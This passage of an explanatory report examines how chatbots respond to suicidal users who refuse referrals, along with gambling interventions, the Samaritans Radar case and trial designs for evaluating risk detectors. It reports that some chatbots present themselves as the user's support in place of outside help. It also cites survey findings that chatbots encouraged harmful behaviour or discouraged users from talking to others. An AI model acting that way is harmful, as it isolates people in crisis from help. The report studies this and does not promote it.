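Persistence in repeating a referral is, on its own, a poor guide to how well a chatbot responds. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral after one refusal but asked about safety every time, and in 76% of conversations it recommended help again after the user had changed the subject. The measure also stops at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that listens for one message and then repeats the referral gets the same score as one that never mentions help again.

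The less persistent chatbots were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and it was nearly as strong when Nepal and colleagues looked only at replies to the first refusal. They consider this behavior a problem because *gatekeeper training*, which teaches members of the public how to respond to someone who may be suicidal, aims to connect that person with help. A chatbot that offers itself instead may make other help seem less necessary.

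Of the 8,818 replies that urged a user to seek outside help after the user had refused to, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them. Most of the 8,818 replies came from the most persistent chatbots, so the overall rate mainly reflects their behavior, but the other chatbots seldom asked either. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest rate, asking in 12% of its replies to refusals.

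This looks like a missed opportunity. In the Koko trial, addressing people's reasons for not using a crisis service made them more likely to report using one. A chatbot could have a similar conversation without limiting people to a fixed menu of reasons, though it might not work as well.

### Newer versions and more serious statements

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in all five. Average persistence fell most in the two OpenAI chatbots, by about half in each. It could not fall much in the two Claude chatbots because it was already close to zero in their older versions.

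The persistence measure may exaggerate the decline. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended help again after the change of subject in 76% of conversations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol did so slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did worse than its predecessor on both measures. The audit can't show why the newer versions changed, but it shows that a company can't assume a new model handles refusals as well as the old one.

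The chatbots responded more strongly to more serious statements. They continued to recommend help through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user had stated an intention to act, compared with 3.0 when the user had expressed only a wish to be dead. They also returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68% of the first group of conversations and 40% of the second. Still, their persistence depended much more on which chatbot it was than on how much danger the user seemed to be in.

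### How far the audit applies to real users

The simulated user gave the same refusals in the same order whatever the chatbot said. Real people may explain themselves, change their minds or get angry. All the conversations were in English, and the user had no age or history for the chatbot to take into account.

Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and safety software that companies may add to their apps. The results therefore cover the models' written replies, but not ChatGPT's helpline panel, its switches between models or its alerts. A ChatGPT user who declined a referral might still see a helpline number on the screen.

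The referral counts are fairly reliable, since two language models agreed on 98.6% of replies. The finer judgements, such as whether a chatbot presented itself as the user's support, are less certain. They come from one language model, which agreed 91% of the time with one person's ratings of 100 replies.

Nobody knows how much it helps for a chatbot to keep suggesting support after a user declines it. People often turn down help at first, so a chatbot that stops after one refusal could leave someone without support they would have accepted a few minutes later. But repetition can drive people away. One person surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Nepal and colleagues write that researchers have yet to test which ways of continuing the conversation best encourage people to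 seek help, so companies don't yet have good reason to assume that more referrals are better.

### What users say they did next

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger group about using AI for emotional support in general.

| | Ajmani and colleagues | Varadarajan and colleagues |
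|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 53 US adults | 202 US adults |
| Recruitment | Website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America | Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research |
| Suicidal thoughts | 4 people had active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot | 52% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year |
| Questions | Mostly open questions about one memorable occasion | Mostly multiple-choice questions about the past 12 months |

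In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they had taken a positive step after talking to the chatbot. About 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers regard as less desirable but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. This is limited evidence against referrals, partly because the sample was small. If 5% of people like them called a helpline, a sample of 53 would include no callers about one time in 15. Most respondents were also not actively suicidal. The survey counted being overwhelmed by a break-up or a family argument as a crisis, and many people in those situations may not have needed a helpline.

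The 60% figure is just as hard to interpret. Some of these people would have called a friend or their therapist anyway, and distress often eases by itself. People who read a mental health charity's newsletter may also be more willing than others to seek help. Asking about a memorable occasion probably drew more dramatic stories, both good and bad. The surveys also couldn't include anyone who had died.

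Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether what chatbots did was linked to what users did afterwards. Of their participants, 89% said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, and almost all of these people approved of the suggestion. But the suggestions had no clear link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). This interval is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

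Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone the user trusted (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). They were also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were. This supports the idea behind Trusted Contact, that people may be easier to steer towards someone they know than towards a service.

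However, the suggestions may not have caused the contact. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having good friends. People who called a friend may also be more likely to remember the suggestion. The survey relied on memories of a whole year. It also did not distinguish between chatbots, so it can't show whether one company's referrals work better than another's.

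### Why people in danger may not want a referral

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), rather than lack of access to care. Most (71%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and only 31% said that professional help was unaffordable. About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

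Neither a helpline number nor an alert to a relative addresses such fears. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid worrying their family may see Trusted Contact as causing that worry. A chatbot that asked about these fears could at least help the person work out whom to contact and what to say, as Ajmani and colleagues recommend.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who is thinking about suicide. The most preferred reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked best and 25% ranked worst. Those without recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation. This preference almost disappeared among participants with two or more signs of high risk, such as active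 suicidal thoughts or a recent psychiatric admission.

Companies can't decide how chatbots should respond to people in crisis by asking users what they like, because people in crisis may benefit from help they don't want. Users who find a chatbot helpful may also be harmed by it. Three quarters of participants said talking to AI was often or very often helpful, and only 3% said it was often or very often harmful. Yet 54% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 67% among participants who had active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 44% among the rest.

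Controlled trials can separate a chatbot's effect from what would have happened anyway. Varadarajan and colleagues write that trials of mental health chatbots have reported fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems. But these trials tend to exclude people at high risk and to use specialised chatbots, so their results may not apply to someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Varadarajan and colleagues also write that no simulated test has been shown to predict what happens to real high-risk users of general-purpose chatbots.

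## Users who object, hide or move elsewhere

People who know that a service monitors them for signs of danger may complain. They may also stop writing or doing what triggers a flag (concealment) or take the risky behaviour to another service (displacement). Complaints attract the most attention, but concealment and displacement are harder to detect because both can look like success in the service's records.

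| Reaction | What the service sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Angry messages, petitions, requests to opt out | Nothing more is needed |
| Concealment | Fewer flags, with the service as busy as before | Harm measured elsewhere, such as in hospital records, does not fall |
| Displacement | Fewer flags and less activity | Activity across all services falls by less, or not at all |

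Suppose the invented service from earlier announces that it monitors its users, and 200 of the 600 at-risk people it used to flag learn to avoid being flagged. It then flags a third fewer at-risk people, although nobody is safer, and its sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%. It still wrongly flags the same 900 people, so the share of its flags that are correct falls from 40% to 31%.

### The withdrawal of Samaritans Radar

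Samaritans, a British helpline charity for people in distress, suspended a detection system after nine days because of complaints. The system, Samaritans Radar, was a free Twitter add-on launched on 29 October 2014. People signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. If a post contained words or phrases suggesting that its writer was struggling, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented it as a second chance to notice a friend's worrying post.

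Samaritans Radar scanned people's posts without asking or telling them. The technology writer Adrian Short started a petition against it. *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (Short, 2014) puts the number of monitored accounts at more than 900,000 one day after the launch. Critics objected to the scanning and to the choice of who received the alerts, because a bully or stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when a target was most distressed.

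The charity at first defended Radar. According to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, it pointed out that people could opt out by sending the charity a message. Short replied that people who had never heard of Radar could not opt out. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature avoids this problem by letting the person at risk choose who gets the alert.

The petition gained 1,253 supporters, about one for every 700 monitored accounts. This ratio is a poor measure of how many people objected, because many of those affected probably didn't know they were being monitored, and people who weren't monitored could also sign. The complaints still exposed a design fault that no accuracy test would have found.

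Samaritans apologised, closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted all its data. Radar's nine days of operation were too short to show whether the alerts helped anyone. The charity had based the idea on a 2013 study that found an association between at-risk tweets and suicide rates, but that association doesn't show that emailing a follower makes anyone safer.

Later disputes have been about the intervention itself. In September 2025, ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to a model they had not chosen. In Britain, gamblers and the horse racing industry have opposed checks on whether customers can afford their losses. Protests show that some people strongly dislike an intervention, but not how many do or whether they are the people at risk. A user who is not at risk but loses access to a favourite model has a fair complaint even if the switch helps somebody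 else, and their annoyance is part of the cost *c* in the break-even rule.

### What gamblers say they would accept

Raja, Kim and colleagues surveyed 362 online gamblers in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US for *Perceptions of AI-Based Interventions Among Online Gamblers*. Participants read short scenarios in which a gambling app flags a customer as possibly having a gambling problem and intervenes. The scenarios varied the intervention, how certain the judgement was, whether an AI or an employee made it, and whether the customer had to comply or was only asked to. Participants rated each intervention on seven-point scales.

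Certainty had the largest effect, and raising it from 0% to 100% improved the ratings by about two points. The ratings did not differ significantly by whether an AI or a person made the judgement, or by whether the customer had a choice. Spending limits were the most popular intervention, but their average ratings of 4.2 to 4.4 were only slightly above the scale's neutral midpoint of 4. Permanent exclusion was the least popular, at about 2.7.

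Raja and colleagues conclude that gamblers support limits at about 25% certainty that a user has a problem, but support exclusion or personal outreach only at around 90%. A quarter of the flags were correct in the earlier gambling model with an AUC of 88%. By this standard, that model would be barely accurate enough for setting limits and far from accurate enough for personal outreach.

People who have received a call seem more welcoming. In the survey of Svenska Spel customers by Håkansson and colleagues, 80% of the 197 respondents said the call had been a mainly good experience and 8% a mainly bad one. One possible reason is that the company usually calls about losses it has on record, which customers can't easily dispute. High losses prompted around 80% of its calls in 2019 and 2020, according to Håkansson and colleagues.

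The survey may also overstate how many customers liked the calls, because most of those invited did not reply, even when offered a gift card worth about €9. If all the non-respondents had disliked the call, the share who liked it would be 17% instead of 80%. The true share is probably much closer to 80% than to 17%, but the survey can't show how close.

It is unclear whether people with gambling problems are more or less receptive to interventions than others. In the survey by Raja and colleagues, those with more severe problems rated the interventions as more desirable and more effective. But Håkansson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which problem gamblers were more likely than others to react badly to such tools. Both findings could be true, because someone can approve of a limit in a hypothetical scenario but resent it during a losing streak.

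Annoyance may also lead customers to gamble elsewhere. Of the 26 Swedish customers whom the call had annoyed or angered, four (15%) had since gambled with a company that was new to them, compared with nine of the other 171 (5%). The difference is of borderline statistical significance and is based on very few people, but it is a reason to track complaints even when most customers are happy.

### Whether people hide what triggers a flag

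Radar's critics also predicted that users would hide. Short wrote that many people on Twitter had said they were censoring their posts or leaving the site, or would do so. He also claimed that Radar was discouraging some people from phoning the Samaritans helpline. The charity named self-censorship among the concerns that led it to suspend Radar. The people reporting these actions and intentions were already angry, and nobody measured what they did. If they did censor themselves, posts containing Radar's key phrases should have become rarer among people who knew about Radar, but not among people who didn't.

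People in crisis have reasons to hide it, such as fear of a police visit, which many Koko users reported. More forceful interventions give them stronger reasons to hide. A detector may therefore miss a larger share of at-risk users after launch, particularly if its developers tested it on messages from people who did not expect anyone to act on what they wrote.

Secret monitoring would prevent this only until people found out, and Radar's users found out within days. It would also deny them the chance to refuse. Services that depend on people confiding in them, such as helplines and mental health chatbots, would be harmed most if people stopped.

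Gamblers can't hide bets from the site that takes them, but they can divide their bets among several sites. Someone who deposits €600 a month with each of three companies deposits €1,800 in total but stays below a €700 threshold at each. This is both displacement and concealment, because some of the gambling moves to other sites and each site has a record of only a moderate amount.

### The Dutch deposit rules

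On 1 October 2024, the Netherlands introduced a threshold for online gambling customers' net deposits, meaning deposits minus withdrawals. The threshold is €700 per calendar month, or €300 for customers under 24, according to *Measurement of effects on online gambling*, an evaluation by the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit. When a customer exceeds it, the company should normally block further deposits until the end of the month, unless it has grounds to believe that the customer can afford to lose more. A separate rule requires customers to contact the company before setting a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24.

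Accounts on licensed sites changed quickly.

| | Before October 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts above the net deposit threshold | 9.7% | 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of revenue from accounts losing more than €1,000 | 74% | 21% |

The first row compares the eight months before the rules with the eight months after. Regression to the mean can't explain these falls, because the figures cover all active accounts rather than accounts picked at an extreme moment. However, the figures don't track individual people, only accounts.

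### One person with several accounts

Each company applies the threshold to its own customers, and the regulator cannot link accounts that one person holds with different companies. A customer might lose €1,500 a month on one site. If that site intervenes, she could open accounts on two others and lose €500 a month on each of the three. The average loss per account would fall by two thirds and no account would show a loss above €1,000, but she would still lose €1,500 a month.

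The number of accounts in use grew by 1.1% a month before the rules and by 2.3% a month afterwards. The next table combines figures from two half-yearly monitoring reports by the regulator Kansspelautoriteit, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2025) and *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026).

| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
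| Accounts used per month | 1.10 million | 1.29 million | 1.38 million |
| Players per month | | 540,000 | 500,000 |
| Monthly loss per account | | €77 | €73 |
| Monthly loss per player | €160 | €117 | €124 |

During 2025, the loss per account fell slightly while the loss per player rose by 6%, so looking only at accounts would have given the false impression that players were still cutting down. Kansspelautoriteit suggests that some players may be opening more accounts to get around the limits. The number of accounts rose again in early 2026 while the number of players held steady (Tupikova, 2026, *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*).

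The last two rows of the table also average over different months. The loss per account covers only months in which someone used the account, while the loss per player covers all six months, whether or not the player gambled. Licensed sites took about €100 million a month from 500,000 monthly players in late 2025, or about €200 per player in a month when they gambled, which is nearly three times the loss per account.

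In the second half of 2025, 60% of players visited only one licensed site. The average across all players was 3.2 sites, so the other 40% must have averaged between six and seven. The same calculation gives between five and six for the first half of the year. A customer with six accounts could deposit €4,200 a month without going over the threshold on any of them.

The player figures come from a panel run by the market research firm GfK, whose software records the websites and apps that some 6,000 people use. Only about 300 of them gamble online. A count of that size typically varies by about 6% through chance, so the rise in losses per player during 2025 may not be real. The earlier fall from €160 to €117, or 27%, is much harder to explain by chance. Licensed sites' total revenue, which doesn't depend on the panel or on how many accounts people hold, was also 16% lower in May 2025 than in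 September 2024. The rules therefore probably reduced losses on licensed sites, though for people who gamble on several sites the reduction was smaller than the account figures suggest.

One remedy would be a single limit across all licensed companies. Michel Groothuizen, chair of the Dutch gambling regulator, says in Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* that the idea is popular with politicians and would end hopping between licensed sites, but would not stop players from switching to illegal ones.

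### Moving to unlicensed sites

The regulator estimates licensed sites' market share by players and by money, and the results seem to conflict. In late 2025, 91% of players in the GfK panel used only licensed sites, or 95% counting those who also used unlicensed ones. But licensed sites took only 53% of the money. The regulator estimates unlicensed sites' revenue from how often people search for their names on Google.

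Both figures could be right if unlicensed sites attract the heaviest gamblers. Together they imply that about 50,000 people a month used unlicensed sites and lost around €1,800 each there, nine times as much as players lost on licensed sites. If so, the high share of players on licensed sites is not reassuring, because those who play elsewhere are the people the rules were meant to protect. However, one of the estimates may be wrong, since 50,000 people correspond to only about 30 members of the panel and search counts are an indirect measure of money.

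The trend is also unclear. *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, Kansspelautoriteit's August 2025 report on a rise in gambling tax, put licensed operators' share of the money at 51%. Evans (2026) reports in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* that the regulator has since published higher figures, most recently in October 2026.

| Published | Period covered | Licensed share of money |
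|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | January to April 2025 | 51% |
| Spring 2026 | First half of 2025 | 56% |
| Spring 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 53% |
| October 2026 | 2024 | 54% |
| October 2026 | 2025 | 59% |

According to the spring 2026 report, the licensed share was slowly declining, but according to the October figures, it rose in the first full year of the deposit rules. The regulator has revised its method more than once. It also removed three unlicensed sites from its data because it suspected that someone had inflated their search counts. In August 2025, it expected unlicensed sites to take €1.2 billion that year. If licensed sites had 59% of the market, the figure was closer to €0.8 billion.

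A fall in the licensed share of the market would not prove that players have moved to unlicensed sites, because the share also falls when players lose less on licensed ones. If licensed sites take €120 million a month and unlicensed sites take €80 million, the licensed share is 60%. If players then lose €30 million less a month on licensed sites and nothing else changes, the share drops to 53%. In 2025, the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, wrote that the licensed share had fallen because the licensed market had shrunk.

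Unlicensed revenue would be a better measure. After the regulator excluded the three suspicious sites, its estimates grew steadily, in line with earlier years, and did not jump when the rules began. Its evaluation of the deposit rules had reported a 23% rise in searches for the 100 biggest illegal sites, from 765,000 to 941,000 a month. If those counts included the suspicious sites, some of the rise may be artificial.

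An industry estimate shows a much larger change. Quality Mark Responsible Affiliates, an advisory board linked to businesses that earn money by sending customers to gambling sites, studied sites that appear in searches for "casino without limits" or "casino without Cruks" (Cruks is the national self-exclusion register). Focus Gaming News' *Dutch study finds rise in traffic to illegal gambling sites* reports that visits to these sites rose from 172,576 in October 2024 to more than a million in March 2025.

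The wording of the searches suggests that some people were looking for a way around the rules. But the figures are for visits, not people or money. The number of unlicensed sites near the top of the search results also rose from 19 to 72, so part of the increase may reflect better marketing by those sites. The board used its findings to argue against further advertising restrictions, which affiliates have a financial interest in opposing.

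The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit (2026), also writes in its annual report that players may be moving to illegal sites because they find the new rules restrictive. It calls this worrying because those sites protect players far less. There is evidence of some displacement, but no reliable estimate of how much.

### Tax and advertising changes

The government also changed other gambling policies before and after the deposit rules took effect. It banned online gambling companies from sponsoring television programmes and events in July 2024, and sport a year later. It raised gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% of revenue in January 2025 and to 37.8% in January 2026. The men's European football championship also increased betting in the summer of 2024, so the months before the deposit rules look unusually busy. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written jointly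 with the finance ministry, concludes that nobody can properly separate the effect of the tax from that of the other changes.

Licensed sites' revenue fell sharply in October 2024, when the deposit rules began, but barely changed between December and January 2025, when the tax rose. This timing suggests that the deposit rules are the most likely cause of the fall.

The tax may even have increased players' losses. After the government announced the tax rise and the deposit rules, companies reduced the share of stakes that their online slot machines pay back. Players kept staking as much as before, so they lost more. Worse odds could also have driven some people to unlicensed sites, in which case the deposit rules did not cause all of the displacement. The sponsorship bans could have reduced gambling by making it less visible, or pushed people to illegal sites by making those sites harder to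 tell from licensed ones.

### Displacement in Britain and Sweden

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* looked at a milder measure, a change to the rules on how online games work. It found no evidence that people had moved to betting shops, casinos or the illegal market afterward. This is weak evidence that nobody moved because, as the Commission acknowledges, the illegal market is hard to measure and the COVID-19 pandemic made it difficult to compare gambling at physical venues before and after the change.

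It is also unlikely to apply to deposit limits. Changing a game's design still lets people gamble as much as they want, so it gives heavy gamblers less reason to leave than a limit does. When Sweden and Switzerland barred people from gambling, many carried on with other companies or across the border.

A phone call leaves the customer free to continue, so it may cause less displacement than a block. The Swedish survey asked customers about every company they used. In the year before the call, 52% had bet on sports with a company other than Svenska Spel, and 36% did so in the ten days or so afterwards. For Svenska Spel itself, the figures were 89% and 79%. Betting with other companies fell more, whereas it should have held up better if the calls had driven many customers away. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who occasionally use a second site are likely to have skipped it in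 any ten-day period.

### Leaving one chatbot for another

Chatbot users can switch services even more easily than gamblers. Someone tired of helpline messages can open another chatbot within seconds, often for free. The audit described earlier found large differences in how long chatbots keep recommending outside help, so that person can find one that gives fewer referrals. The people who leave may also be those in the most danger, as the Dutch figures weakly suggest for gamblers.

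From its own data, a chatbot company can tell that a user stopped writing after a referral, but not whether they switched to another chatbot, felt better, found help or came to harm. Software like GfK's, which records all the apps and websites a person uses, could show whether people switch, although it would need a far larger panel to include enough people in crisis.

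## How to test whether a system reduces harm

The most reliable test is to choose at random which people get help, then count harm the same way in both groups. Randomising only flagged people shows whether the intervention works for them. To find out whether the detector is useful, a service must also test the intervention on people it has not flagged.

### What to randomise

In the simplest trial, the software flags people as usual, but for a random half it only records the flag and nobody acts on it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, did this with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals who had a sudden decline in kidney function. Doctors saw a pop-up alert for about half of them. They ordered slightly more tests and fluids for those patients, but the patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with a visible alert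 had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those whose alert was only recorded.

When a trial randomly assigns flagged people to receive the intervention or not, regression to the mean affects both groups equally, because everyone in the trial was flagged. But the trial can't show whether detection adds anything over treating everyone. Testing that requires four groups: flagged people with and without the intervention, and unflagged people with and without it.

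At each of two hypothetical gambling sites, software flags 1,500 of the 10,000 customers. Both sites phone a random half of the flagged customers and a random half of the others, then measure how many come to harm within a year.

| | Harmed without a call | Harmed with a call | Cases prevented per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, flagged | 10% | 8% | 20 |
| Site A, not flagged | 2% | 1.9% | 1 |
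| Site B, flagged | 10% | 9.5% | 5 |
| Site B, not flagged | 2% | 1% | 10 |

Calling flagged customers would prevent more harm at Site A than at Site B, although flagged customers at both sites are five times as likely to come to harm as the rest. A large enough trial among flagged customers would also find that calls help at both sites. At Site A, calling every flagged customer would prevent 30 cases of harm and calling all 10,000 customers would prevent about 39, so calling only flagged customers gives most of the benefit with 15% of the calls. At Site B, calling every flagged customer would prevent only about 8 cases, because the detector flags the people in most danger and a call does little for them. Calling 1,500 customers picked at random there would prevent about 14, and calling everyone would prevent about 93.

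Medical researchers use this design to find out whether a laboratory test should guide treatment. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes a lung cancer trial that used a genomic test to sort early-stage patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, then randomly assigned patients within each group to chemotherapy or observation.

Real interventions can behave as they do at Site B. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials that sent randomly chosen community college students in New York reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The best students to remind were those with a middling chance of applying. Reminding only those least likely to apply, as a college with a limited budget might have done if it followed a risk model, would have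 worked very poorly. Reminding the best-chosen half would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

The same pattern may not hold for suicidal crises, which are very different from forgetting a form. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets and found that the relationship between risk and benefit varied by field. A service therefore has to measure that relationship in its own field.

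The four-group design needs a larger sample, because detecting a difference between the effects in two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. It also requires intervening with people who probably don't need it, which is acceptable for a message but not for a police visit.

A third option is to randomise the whole system, so that some schools, clinics or regions have detection and others don't. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes a version in which researchers never test the control group, which is useful where testing everyone would be impractical or unethical. Randomising the whole system is also the best way to detect whether monitoring makes people hide what they are doing. In a trial with silent flags, the software monitors everyone, so people in both groups may do so. If only some schools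 monitor their pupils, researchers can compare self-harm between schools, including among pupils who have learned to avoid a flag.

The drawback is that most people in both groups get no intervention. At Site A, calling every flagged customer would reduce harm among them from 10% to 8%, but harm across all customers only from 3.2% to 2.9%. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, describe a trial of this kind with 73 US schools and about 38,000 pupils. Around half the schools introduced software that flags pupils at risk of dropping out. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions, low grades or the other outcomes they measured.

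### When a service won't randomise individuals

Services often refuse to leave some flagged people without help. Three other designs are then possible, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Sites that have started with sites still waiting | Without the system, outcomes at all sites would have changed over time in the same way |
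| Threshold comparison | People just above the threshold with people just below it | Nothing else differs abruptly at the threshold |
| Before and after, with a parallel group | The change among people who got the intervention with the change in a similar group | Without the intervention, both groups would have changed by the same amount |

In a **staggered rollout**, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. The VA used this design to test a programme for patients taking opioid painkillers, in which a model called STORM estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan. At first, every medical centre had to review the care of patients in the top 1% of risk. After about nine months, a random half of the centres had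 to expand their reviews to the top 5%, and the others followed six months later.

The trial compared 44,042 patients whose risk fell between those two thresholds. Staff reviewed the care of 4% of patients before their centre expanded the programme and 30% after. The main outcomes, which were recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events, did not change significantly. But the odds of dying within about four months were 22% lower (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%), a rare sign from a randomised trial that acting on a risk model might save lives.

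This result depends on statistical adjustment, because the unadjusted death rates were 6.9% with the expanded programme and 6.7% without it. Unadjusted rates can mislead in a staggered rollout because the intervention always comes after the control period, so other changes over time get mixed up with its effect. Sites still waiting to start may also copy those that have started, which would make the programme look less effective.

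Waiting periods can also reveal regression to the mean. *Hotspotters Project*, the plan for a Dutch trial of patients who use a lot of health care, includes waiting periods of two to eight months. The researchers expect patients' use of care to fall during the longer waits, before anyone intervenes.

A threshold comparison measures harm among people just above and just below the score that triggers an intervention. If a site calls everyone who scores 80 or more, customers who score 79 and 80 are almost identical except that only the second group gets a call. A sudden drop in harm at 80 would suggest that the calls work. The comparison fails if staff can adjust scores, if another measure starts at the same score, or if people can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. For example, some Dutch gamblers may deliberately stop just short of the €700 monthly deposit threshold, and they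 may be more careful than those who go over it.

Perdomo and colleagues used this method to evaluate software that estimated Wisconsin pupils' risk of dropping out. The scores were accurate. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. Being placed in a higher risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%. Even with almost ten years of data, the study could not rule out that the system had no effect.

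According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the study also can't show which interventions worked, because nobody systematically recorded what schools did after a flag. A threshold comparison only applies to people near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about those with the highest scores, who may matter most.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have done as well by directing help to struggling schools, without scoring individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. Only a trial that included unflagged pupils could confirm this.

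A **before-and-after comparison with a parallel group** is the weakest of the three designs, because the people who get the intervention usually differ from those who don't. Researchers can check whether the two groups were changing in the same way before the intervention, as McCarthy and colleagues did for REACH VET.

Still, any reasonable parallel group is much better than none. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports a randomised trial of intensive support for patients who were often in hospital. Hospital admissions among supported patients fell by 38 percentage points in the six months after they enrolled, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group, and about 62% of both groups were readmitted within 180 days of discharge. *Digital health tools and point solutions* warns that vendors of health software sometimes calculate savings by comparing patients' costs with the same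 patients' costs in the previous year. That method would have attributed the whole fall in admissions to the programme.

### How low reach hides an effect

Low reach shrinks the effect that an intention-to-treat analysis measures. Suppose a phone call prevents 20% of harm among people who answer, but only 30% of people answer. If those who answer are at average risk, harm across everyone assigned to a call falls by 6%. This is the right figure for a service deciding whether to make the calls, because the service will also fail to reach most people.

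To estimate the effect on people who answered, a researcher can divide the overall effect by the difference between the groups in the share of people reached. In this example, 6% divided by 0.3 gives 20%. This works only if being assigned to a call doesn't affect people who don't answer. If a missed call from a gambling company worries or annoys them, the estimate is wrong.

The same calculation can show whether a result is plausible. In the STORM trial, the expanded programme increased the share of patients whose care staff reviewed by about 26 percentage points. If these extra reviews were the only reason for the 22% fall in the odds of death, each would have had to reduce a patient's risk of dying by about 80%, which very few medical treatments do. Staff may have chosen to review the patients in most danger, or the "very high risk" label may have changed care in other ways, but the true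 reduction is probably smaller than 22%.

Comparing people the service reached with people it did not avoids dilution, but it misleads if the two groups already differed in their risk of harm. In the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in the 1960s and 1970s, men who took most of their pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who did not. The pills did nothing, so the difference came from the men themselves. People who answer a call from a gambling company, or open a message about suicide, may differ from others in similar ways.

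Statistical adjustment can remove much of this bias if researchers know enough about each person. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that modern methods had reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Murray and Hernán's own analyses gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points, with wide margins of error. They had 39 measurements for each person from the start of the trial, and doctors repeated most of them every four months. A gambling site or chatbot company rarely knows that much about its users' health or lives.

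Another method keeps the benefit of random assignment by comparing patients in both groups who were predicted to be similarly likely to engage with the support. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) made these predictions using information from before the trial. Among the fifth of patients predicted to be most likely to engage, 19% of those offered support were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 31% of those in the control group.

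This may be a real benefit that the main analysis missed. But the evidence comes from only 156 patients, and the difference at 180 days, the trial's main outcome, was not statistically significant. The researchers tested several outcomes in progressively smaller groups, which increases the chance of a false positive. Some of the researchers also worked for the organisation that ran the programme.

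### How many people a trial needs

Deaths are so rare, even among flagged people, that a trial has to be enormous to detect a change in them. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups with outcome rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

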